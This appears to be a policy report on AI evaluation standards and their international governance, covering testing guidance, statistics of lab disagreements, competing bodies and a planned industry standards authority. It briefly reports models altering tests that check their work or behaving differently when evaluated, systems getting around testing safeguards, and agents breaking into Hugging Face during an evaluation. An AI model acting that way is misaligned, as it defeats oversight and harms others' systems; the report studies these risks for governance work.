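The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* is written for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers *automated evaluations*, in which software or another AI model grades the answers, and assumes the evaluator is using an existing test.

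An evaluator begins with the objective, because comparing two models for a customer requires different tests and reporting than assessing whether one of them could help with cyberattacks. The evaluator then defines the ability to be measured, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and explains why the chosen test measures it. A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. The test behind the Farsi result lacked construct validity because it was meant to measure caution but partly measured incompetence.

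The protocol is the full set of procedures for choosing questions, wording prompts, running the model and scoring its answers. The Network wants scoring to be the same for every model in a comparison. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. An evaluator who wants to know the most that each model can do may have to use different prompts and settings for each.

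The most specific advice is about elicitation. Evaluators should divide their questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, about 70% to 80% for improving prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Otherwise an evaluator could keep adjusting the prompt until it happened to suit the questions used for the final score. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and rejected, how many attempts the model had, which company's servers ran it, and whether its safeguards were on.

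Evaluators debug throughout the evaluation. A model may find the answers online, alter the test that checks its work, or behave differently if it detects that it is being evaluated. A hosting company may also be running a weakened version of the model without the evaluator knowing. The Network recommends running small trials, reading transcripts (especially of failures and odd results), and comparing early scores with published ones.

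The guide leaves out a good deal:

- building new tests;
- tests of agents;
- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- *propensity* tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- expert assessment of professional skills;
- *uplift* studies, which measure how much a model helps a person compared with, say, an internet search;
- open-world evaluations, a newer field; and
- the interpretation of results.

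These omissions matter a lot for a test of cyber misuse. The guide would help an institute run a quiz on hacking knowledge, but it gives much less help with testing an agent that attacks a computer network, checking whether a determined user can get around safeguards, or measuring how much a beginner gains from the model. It also doesn't cover how to decide whether a score is too high. The members chose agents as the focus of their next guidance.

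### A debt to an American draft

Much of the guide is based on NIST AI 800-2, a draft by CAISI on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026. The Network took its three design principles for a protocol from the draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The guide also refers readers to the draft for more detail on choosing tests, elicitation, scoring and writing code. NIST's term for elicitation is "performance optimisation".

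Borrowing from a member's draft saved time and gives American testers less reason to follow a separate method. NIST had said in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Britain also contributed its elicitation procedure, and Singapore its advice on testing applications. But the July guide cites NIST's text as an initial public draft. If NIST revises it, the members will have to choose between following the revision and keeping a method that NIST has dropped.

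The draft's coverage was also open to challenge. Princeton University researchers submitted findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In August NIST issued another draft, AI 200-2, to help organisations design their own evaluations instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Tailored tests may well serve a hospital or a bank better, but they will be harder for a foreign regulator to compare.

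### A nine-point gap

Suppose two institutes test the same model, each on its own random sample of 200 questions from a large bank. Institute A scores the model at 62% (124 correct answers) and Institute B at 71% (142). Does B's result contradict A's?

Chance could account for some of the gap, because one sample may have been easier. The *standard error* shows how much the gap would typically vary if both institutes repeated the exercise with new samples:

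√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.047

The standard error is about 4.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the nine-point gap, from just below zero to about 18 points. If the two institutes' methods were equivalent, a gap of nine points or more would occur by chance in about one comparison in 18. The result is suggestive, but not enough to show that the institutes are measuring differently.

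They could narrow the uncertainty by using the same 200 questions. Suppose the two runs then differed on 42 of them, with B's correct on 30 and A's on 12. The gap would still be nine points, but its standard error would fall to about 3.2 points, and chance would be a much less likely explanation. They could instead keep separate samples and ask about 1,900 questions each, which would bring the margin of error down to three points.

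Asking more questions will not close a gap caused by differences in how the institutes elicit the model. Suppose that both samples are equally hard and the model can answer 142 questions in each. Institute B gives it room to reason, but Institute A sets a shorter limit, which cuts the model off before it reaches the answer to 18 of the 142. A reports 62% and B reports 71%, as before. Now suppose each institute asks 2,000 questions and the same share of answers is cut off. The gap stays at nine points while its standard error falls to about 1.5 points, so the institutes become very sure of a difference that comes entirely from A's settings.

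In the pilot, the American and British reading scores were 9.4 points apart, with stated uncertainties of only 0.3 and 0.4 points, so chance does not explain the gap. Better statistics, such as the mixed models that ExecutiveGov says NIST has highlighted, can describe the uncertainty more precisely. But the institutes would still have to compare prompts, limits and transcripts to find out why their scores differed.

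Careful elicitation also uses up questions. If each institute followed the Network's rule of thumb and kept 20% to 30% of its 200 questions for the final score, that score would be based on only 40 to 60 questions, and the standard error of the gap would be between 8.6 and 10.5 points. The Network acknowledges that the right split depends on how many questions there are, and a secret test of dangerous knowledge may have few.

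### Is the science too young for limits?

The joint tests support the view that binding thresholds would be premature. If the law restricted any model scoring above 65%, Institute A would clear the model in the example and Institute B would not. Developers would also have a reason to do a poor job of eliciting their own models' capabilities. Tests become too easy as models improve, and a limit written into a treaty would be slow to change. The members admitted that two of the three benchmarks in their pilot were probably already too easy to distinguish between good models. In the second exercise, they warned readers not to take the results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

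Other industries have set limits before the science was settled. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommended that workers receive no more than 50 millisieverts of radiation a year, although the harm from low doses was uncertain. In 1990, after new studies of atomic bomb survivors, it reduced the limit to an average of 20. Toxicologists often set a safe daily intake for a food additive by taking the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals and dividing it by 100. They don't know that 100 is the right number, but they use it to allow for uncertainty about how animals differ from people and how people differ from one another.

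The radiation example is less comparable to AI than it seems, because a millisievert means the same thing in every laboratory. The commission could measure the dose even though it was unsure about the harm, while AI testers are unsure about both the harm and the measurement. The food example is closer, since experiments on rats are also a poor substitute for what regulators want to know, so regulators leave a wide safety margin.

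A margin could work for AI too. If experts expect serious danger when a model scores about 75%, a provisional rule might set the trigger at 55% and require further testing and stronger safeguards, with a review after a year. Institutes A and B would still disagree about the score, but both would require the extra tests. Developers of harmless models would face some unnecessary delay, which is easier to accept than an unnecessary ban.

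Some governments have set limits without waiting for better science. The EU has a computing threshold for systemic risk, and China has pass marks for chatbots. Both are rough, and each applies under one jurisdiction's law. The immaturity of the science is therefore a more convincing argument against a permanent international limit on dangerous capabilities than against provisional limits in general.

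It also treats two problems as one. Thurnherr observes that the likelihood and consequences of a risk are matters for evidence, while a threshold may be a political decision that each country wants to make for itself. Two governments could agree that a model gives a beginner a 5% better chance of a successful cyberattack and still disagree about whether to allow the model, and better testing would not settle that disagreement.

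The members could at least say when testing would be mature enough to support thresholds. Neither the February text nor the July guide sets a level of agreement between laboratories at which thresholds would become reasonable, so anyone who finds it convenient could keep saying it is too early. The pilot suggests that laboratories can agree closely. After the teams had corrected their software, their three mathematics scores were within 1.6 points of one another. The Network could ask that independent runs of a cyber test agree about as closely before any government bases a limit on the result.

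## Competing intergovernmental bodies and declarations, 2025 to 2026

Laboratories whose scores differ can compare their software and settings, but governments have no such procedure for deciding whose standard to use. Countries might fail to agree on a single standard even if all of them would gain from having one.

### Why each side holds out

Suppose two blocs of countries, A and B, have each written a safety standard for frontier models. A bloc's payoff includes everything it cares about, such as safer models, easier trade, influence, and the effort of rewriting its own rules.

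| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt A's standard | 4 | 2 |
| Both adopt B's standard | 2 | 4 |
| The blocs stay apart | 1 | 1 |

Both blocs prefer either common standard to none, but each prefers its own. If A could prove it would never give in, B would do best to accept A's standard, for a payoff of 2. B knows this, so it tries to look just as stubborn. While neither gives in, each gets a payoff of 1.

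Now suppose each bloc must choose without knowing the other's choice. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each gives in one time in four. If both give in, they swap standards and still differ, so each gets 1. If A expects B to follow these odds, A's average payoff from holding out is 4 × ¼ + 1 × ¾ = 1.75. Its average payoff from giving in is 1 × ¼ + 2 × ¾, which is also 1.75, so A has no reason to change its own odds. The blocs end up with a common standard only three times in eight, and their average payoff is lower than the 2 that even the losing side gets when they agree.

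If staying apart is worth 3 points to each bloc, neither will accept the other's standard, which is worth only 2. Compensating B would not help, because A would have to give up one of its 4 points to bring B up to 3, leaving A with the same 3 it would get by staying apart. If staying apart is worth between 2 and 3, both can gain from a bargain. At 2.5, for example, both do better with a package in which A gets its way on half the questions and B on the other half, for an average of 3 each.

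The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied real disputes of this kind in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that in communications, states mostly disagreed about which beneficial deal to choose, and that power decided the matter. Many other scholars saw international institutions as a way for states to overcome mistrust and reach a deal that benefits everyone. In Krasner's account, a powerful state could influence who took part, set the rules of the negotiation, or change what the other side stood to gain or lose. States agreed on how to share radio frequencies, where a country that ignored its neighbours risked having its own broadcasts drowned out. They reached no comparable agreement on photographing other countries from satellites, which a strong state could do alone.

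Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe argued in *Setting International Standards* (2003) that the advantage in bodies such as ISO goes to whoever arrives early with an agreed national position. European countries usually have one standards organisation each, directly linked to the international body. American standards come from many competing organisations, so American firms often learn of a proposal late and then pay to switch to the new standard. On this theory, the United States has more reason than Europe to keep AI standards away from such bodies, although it holds the chair and secretariat of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI.

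Nobody has measured what governments gain or lose by sharing AI standards, and the answer probably differs from one part of a standard to another. Separate vocabularies inconvenience everyone, but a separate limit on releasing models is more attractive, at least to a government with a large home market and its own frontier developers. That government can keep its tests secret and avoid slowing its companies down on a rival's advice. The United States and China best fit this description. A serious accident could change their position by making separate rules look more dangerous.

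### The attempts in order

| Arrangement | Who takes part | How it decides | Powers over standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain | Each government chooses whether to sign | None |
| UN scientific panel, created August 2025 | 40 experts serving as individuals | The experts agree on a report | Can assess evidence but not prescribe policy |
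| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Each government chooses whether to sign | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, first held July 2026 | Open to all UN members | Discussion without binding decisions | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, signed July 2026 | 38 founding members, including China, Russia and Brazil | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if that fails | Aligning and coordinating technical standards |
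| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | Each chooses whether to sign | None; the signatories ask for mandatory testing and possibly a new body |
| UN Security Council meeting, 23 September 2026 | 15 members | Nine votes and no veto | Can bind states on peace and security, but does not write technical standards |
| US–China dialogue, announced September 2026 | Two governments | Both must agree | None announced |
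| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Each chooses whether to sign | A promised common framework, with nobody appointed to write it |

Ministers in Seoul had promised to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit of February 2025, but they did not agree on any. The summit's main statement was about open, inclusive and sustainable AI, and China signed it. The British government refused to sign, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

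In its *AI Action Plan* that July, the Trump administration complained that bodies including the UN, the OECD and the ITU had proposed burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. It also said that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted American officials to use their positions in these bodies to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", a phrase NIST later used about the Network. This is close to what bloc A does in the game, since the administration accepted that international standards would exist and wanted them to be American.

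At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration that covered initiatives including a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices for trustworthy AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. That position was compatible with endorsing the declaration, which did not require any country to change its rules.

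### The United Nations studies and talks

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325 (2025) set up two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research for governments but does not recommend rules. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the panel promised to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. The Dialogue held its first session the same month.

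When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against. Its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks that neither body can lead to binding regulation, and he notes that governments are not discussing a treaty. The panel could still help people who write standards. A committee choosing a cyber test has to know which abilities make an attack more likely. A Chinese or American official may find it easier to accept an answer from a UN panel than from the other country's laboratory, although someone else would have to turn that answer into a test.

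### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a new organisation for AI in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and countries from Africa and Asia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. By November, 38 countries had signed, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*.

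The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature was the first to ratify it, on 6 November, as Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. Article 3 gives WAICO the job of aligning and coordinating members' "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards" and promoting interoperability. Other functions include training, scientific cooperation, open-source development, and matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. None of the functions he lists involves testing models, certifying companies or inspecting data centres. He suggests that WAICO could one day produce legally binding principles, but its members would first have to agree to be bound.

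A Council of all members makes WAICO's decisions. Two-thirds of members form a quorum, and the Council must seek consensus before voting. If all 38 founders ratify, the quorum will be 26, and if all 26 vote, 18 votes will be enough to pass a decision. Fewer than half of the members could therefore approve a text on AI testing, probably much faster than SC 42 could. Companies can help fund WAICO with the Council's approval, so it could face the same questions about industry influence as ISO.

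"Aligning" standards might only mean publishing a table that compares them. It could also mean that members agree on a position before they vote in ISO or the ITU, which could matter more than anything WAICO itself publishes. If only SC 42's 49 participating members voted on a draft standard, 13 votes against would defeat it. WAICO's members do not all sit on that committee and are not obliged to vote together, but a shared position would make voting together easier.

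In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that China could benefit from WAICO even if the organisation does not replace existing bodies. China could use it to make its approach to AI governance seem normal, and members could then promote that approach elsewhere. Caster objects to this approach because he thinks it gives states control over information at the expense of human rights.

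Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO is mainly about rules. She sees it as a way to bring together projects that China already runs with individual countries. Xi Jinping's promises at the launch support her reading. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, open cooperation centres with six regional groups and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. These offers are useful to poorer countries, but none of them requires an agreed safety standard.

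Blablová thinks Chinese norms may spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. Many companies and governments already use Chinese models because they are cheap and anyone can download them. A ministry that builds its services on such a model may find Chinese tests and documentation the easiest to use, but it does not have to adopt China's political rules. The pass marks in GB/T 45654 depend partly on content that the Chinese government prohibits, and a government such as Brazil's or Kenya's would presumably want to prohibit different content.

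Xi has said that China wants a larger role for the UN, coordinated technical standards and help for the Global South. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that Chinese officials often make about American limits on technology exports. In *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Chinese government also supported work on AI standards through the older bodies, ISO, IEC and the ITU.

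It is unclear whether a WAICO standard would meet the WTO's test, which requires openness to all WTO members. WAICO is open to all states, and its Council approves each application. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory, and China would not accept it as a state. The ITU also excludes Taiwan, yet governments treat ITU standards as international, so this may not be much of an obstacle in practice.

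The European Union's absence from WAICO is more significant. According to an article on Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, the EU has not joined because its regulatory approach under the AI Act is unlikely to be compatible with WAICO's. European companies would gain little from a second set of standards that gave them no presumption of compliance in the EU.

### The September call and the Security Council

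European governments asked for much stricter measures. On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Dutch government released it the next day. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it. They warned of capable systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

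The leaders mainly asked for mandatory testing of frontier models, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee the models, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). This would extend abroad a kind of duty that the EU already imposes at home. European regulators have the same interest in common rules as DuPont had in Cihon's example.

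Mandatory testing needs an agreed test and an agreed limit. The 21 countries could settle both among themselves and apply them to any company that wanted to sell in their markets. But the United States and China did not join (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026), and those two governments could most easily gain access to a laboratory before it releases a model. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls that week for coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

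The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. The Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state, and it can do so when it finds a threat to international peace. The United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it cannot force either to accept the other's limits. It would be more useful for backing a rule that both had already agreed on.

### Washington and Beijing talk directly

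After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions"). Fort had proposed in 2024 that the two countries begin with incident response.

An incident channel needs only a little standardisation. The two sides must agree on which incidents warrant a call. A theft of model weights probably would, and so would a model that breaks out of a test and reaches another company's computers, although in that second case the government concerned might prefer to investigate quietly first. If the two sides agree on a few such categories and on what information to send, they will in effect have written a small standard for each other.

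Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

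Fort expected other countries to adopt a standard that both powers supported. Those countries currently have no such standard to accept or reject, because neither government has published a common definition or method.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The result was a declaration that companies as well as governments could sign. The list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains nine of each:

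- *governments*: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom;
- *companies*: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

The list has changed at least once. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and six governments, but not Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom. The text also differs slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft, but it matters because whether anyone checks a developer's claims is one of the questions governments most need to settle.

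Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three large American developers have therefore made commitments to foreign governments without their own government joining, but no Chinese developer has done so.

The signatories' most important promise is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want to support it with common technical standards, tools and methods that cover cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. They also see a role for the Network in making results comparable. They did not choose an author for the framework, set a date for it or decide how to settle disagreements. Four of the nine governments (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are members of the Network and could start the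 work there, but the American institute wrote the draft on which much of the Network's guidance depends.

The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to create a public repository. This is the most practical part of the declaration, because a standard format could require the methodological details that explained most of the differences between laboratories in the Network's pilot.

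The exception for sensitive findings is necessary, but it could make the repository misleading. Suppose an institute runs ten tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks. Eight give reassuring results and two suggest that the model can do serious damage. If the institute withholds those two because they may show an attacker what to try, readers of the repository will see only the eight reassuring results. The signatories could avoid this by publishing a notice for every test, with its subject and date, and keeping only the details secret, but they did not commit to doing so.

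Another commitment is to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Deferring to national authorities makes the declaration easier to sign but limits what it can achieve. Japan and France could set different limits for the same model, and a developer that met each country's limit in that country would fulfill the commitment. Because the standards need only be "recognized", one authority could also accept another's standard without a new treaty.

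The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise goes further than most product standards would, since it covers models that have no customers yet, but a company cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. The promise to support independent evaluation is much looser. It applies "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets outsiders evaluate its models on its own terms would not have to change anything.

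The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing information quickly, but they committed only to exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The French safety organisation CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, as Stanciuc reports, and it contains no shared limits on risk. That criticism is fair, but it is hard to see how nine governments and nine companies could have agreed on limits in one meeting when the Network's members had not produced any in two years.

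In terms of the two-bloc game, the signatories have agreed to compare standards while each keeps its own. This may give them some of the benefit of a common standard without anyone having to accept the payoff of 2. Its success will depend on whether they publish results that are inconvenient for their own companies.

### Countries outside the two blocs

Most countries have no frontier developer to protect. Many of them want access to AI and a say in its rules without having to choose between Washington and Beijing. Kenya belongs to the Network and has also signed the WAICO agreement. Indonesia signed the Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety in 2024 and became a founding member of WAICO in 2026.

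In July 2024, African governments endorsed the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which sets out their priorities. According to the ITU, the strategy's benchmarks cover data sovereignty, trusted digital infrastructure and ethical use of AI. By April 2025, 22 countries had begun drafting national strategies along the same lines. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the launch of WAICO that it could become a leading institution for the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same audience that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology. A small group that writes a good cyber test will still face this objection when it asks everyone else to use the test.

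For these governments, a dispute over how to test the most dangerous models may seem less pressing than who owns their citizens' data or whether they can afford computing power. WAICO offers them something on computing power. The Paris Declaration is mostly about testing, although its signatories want to make evaluation methods more accessible to countries in other regions.

Some middle-sized economies have tried to gain influence through established standards bodies. In June 2026 South Korea and four other economies agreed to draft AI standards together and submit them to SC 42 (The Korea Times, 2026). Kim Dae-ja, the head of South Korea's standards agency, presented the agreement as a way to bring more voices into AI standardisation. Together the five have five votes in the committee, and they can share the cost of experts whom each would struggle to pay for alone. If Mattli and Büthe are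 right that arriving early with an agreed text is an advantage, joint drafts may give these countries more influence than another declaration would.

The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, questions whether countries need identical rules. It compares the EU, which uses legal duties to reduce bias, with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which relies on voluntary standards and notices to users. It argues that different institutions can achieve similar results, which it calls functional equivalence. This approach is reasonable for many ordinary uses of AI. It is harder to apply to frontier models, because governments would have to know what each regulatory system achieves, and voluntary notices to users would not prevent a model from attacking a power grid.

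Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil and Japan, so both blocs and several of the countries between them would take part. It works by consensus and its communiqués are not binding, so Britain would probably do better to ask for a common report format or a list of reportable incidents than for a limit on what models may do.

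## Companies plan their own standards body, 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a version without government involvement. These companies have computing power, unreleased models and testing experience that SC 42 and most safety institutes lack, so they could probably write a detailed testing standard sooner. But they would be setting rules for their own products, and perhaps for their competitors' too.

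The leading developers already had an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. It has published guidance on safety frameworks and evaluations, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. Companies can ignore the guidance, and the Forum does not license models or punish developers.

### Hassabis's proposal

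In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants a standards body whose board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights. Less capable models would be exempt.

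In Hassabis's wording, developers would at first voluntarily submit models "up to 30 days before release", so a developer could comply by submitting a model only a few days before launch. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be stricter. The body would test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, deception, and attempts to get around safeguards, and would work with government laboratories on national security. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

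Hassabis suggests initially updating the tests every three months, whereas SC 42 often allows 36 months for a single standard. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so developers could not tune their models to the questions. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. Hassabis does not say what result would count as a pass, or who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory.

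### How FINRA works

His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered staff. Congress authorised such associations in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor started work the next year. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, told Congress in *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Capital Markets* (2023) that the federal government appoints none of its board members, officers or employees. Public members outnumber industry members on the board.

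FINRA's power still comes from the law. The Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA*. A firm that loses its membership can therefore no longer operate as a broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, must approve most of FINRA's rules and inspects or reviews its work about 40 times a year.

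FINRA uses its powers, though mostly against individuals. In 2025 it expelled one firm, suspended four and barred 187 people from the industry. It also imposed $74.2 million in fines, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

An AI body without government backing could copy FINRA's committees and its public-majority board, but it would lack most of the rest:

| | FINRA | AI body without government backing |
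|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Voluntary; a developer can stay out or leave |
| Money | Mostly fees from members; the SEC receives any changes for review | Contributions that a founder could cut after an unwelcome result |
| Rules | Mostly need SEC approval | Need only the body's own approval |
| Inspection | Members must submit to examinations | Developers decide by contract what the body sees |
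| Penalties | Fines, suspension, and expulsion that closes the business | Fines if members agree to them; an expelled developer can keep selling |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the federal courts | Whatever process the members create |

The number of members matters too. FINRA can expel a broker without endangering its own budget. If three founders funded an AI body equally, the body would lose a third of its income by expelling one of them, and the expelled company could still release models.

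### From a White House draft to the Standards Authority

The proposal quickly attracted support. Kahn reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on a framework. Under it, outsiders would test frontier models before release, and a US-led body with international reach would set standards, certify compliance and could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. All three also warned of threats to national security.

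On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would have overseen the new body. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators, although the Commodity Futures Trading Commission also oversees a self-regulator for futures firms. Neither agency's law was written for AI developers, so compulsory membership would probably have needed an act of Congress.

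The White House drafted an executive order but did not issue it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that relays reporting by The Information, an American technology publication. According to that reporting, the draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

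The companies have confirmed only the outline. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

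The Authority would reportedly have four jobs:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release;
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how developers should carry out voluntary safety promises they have already made; and
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The third job could be more useful than it sounds, because the companies that promised in Seoul to publish risk thresholds could each interpret that promise differently. A common interpretation would let outsiders compare the companies. Qualified auditors would also help Illinois when its audit requirement starts.

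An incident rule would soon require the Authority to decide questions that are awkward for its founders: whether a developer must report an incident that begins in an internal test, how quickly, and whether its competitors may read the report. One such incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

### What the founders had not decided

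In late September the working group was still discussing whether the Authority should run tests itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this work. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up and wanted the Authority to add its own tests. CAISI also lacked stable leadership. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months.

If both organisations tested the same model, they might get different scores, as safety institutes have. The Authority could instead write the testing method and leave sensitive tests to CAISI. This arrangement would suit cyber and biological tests, because a private body without a formal government role may not have access to secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do.

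The founders also had not settled who could join. The Authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, but the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. A high threshold would leave out models nearly as dangerous as the founders' own, while a low one would bring in competitors that had no part in choosing it.

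Even finding neutral leaders may be difficult. The reported candidates for scientific adviser included Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. He knows the subject well, but these roles tie him to a company the Authority would assess and to the government centre it would have to divide the work with. Some of the reported candidates for leading positions had not yet been approached.

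Several of these companies also helped draw up the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland. The principles call for caution with frontier AI and for human accountability, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (4 December 2026) states that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. They add a public statement of values to the Authority's plan, but no test or means of enforcement.

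### Expertise, money and speed

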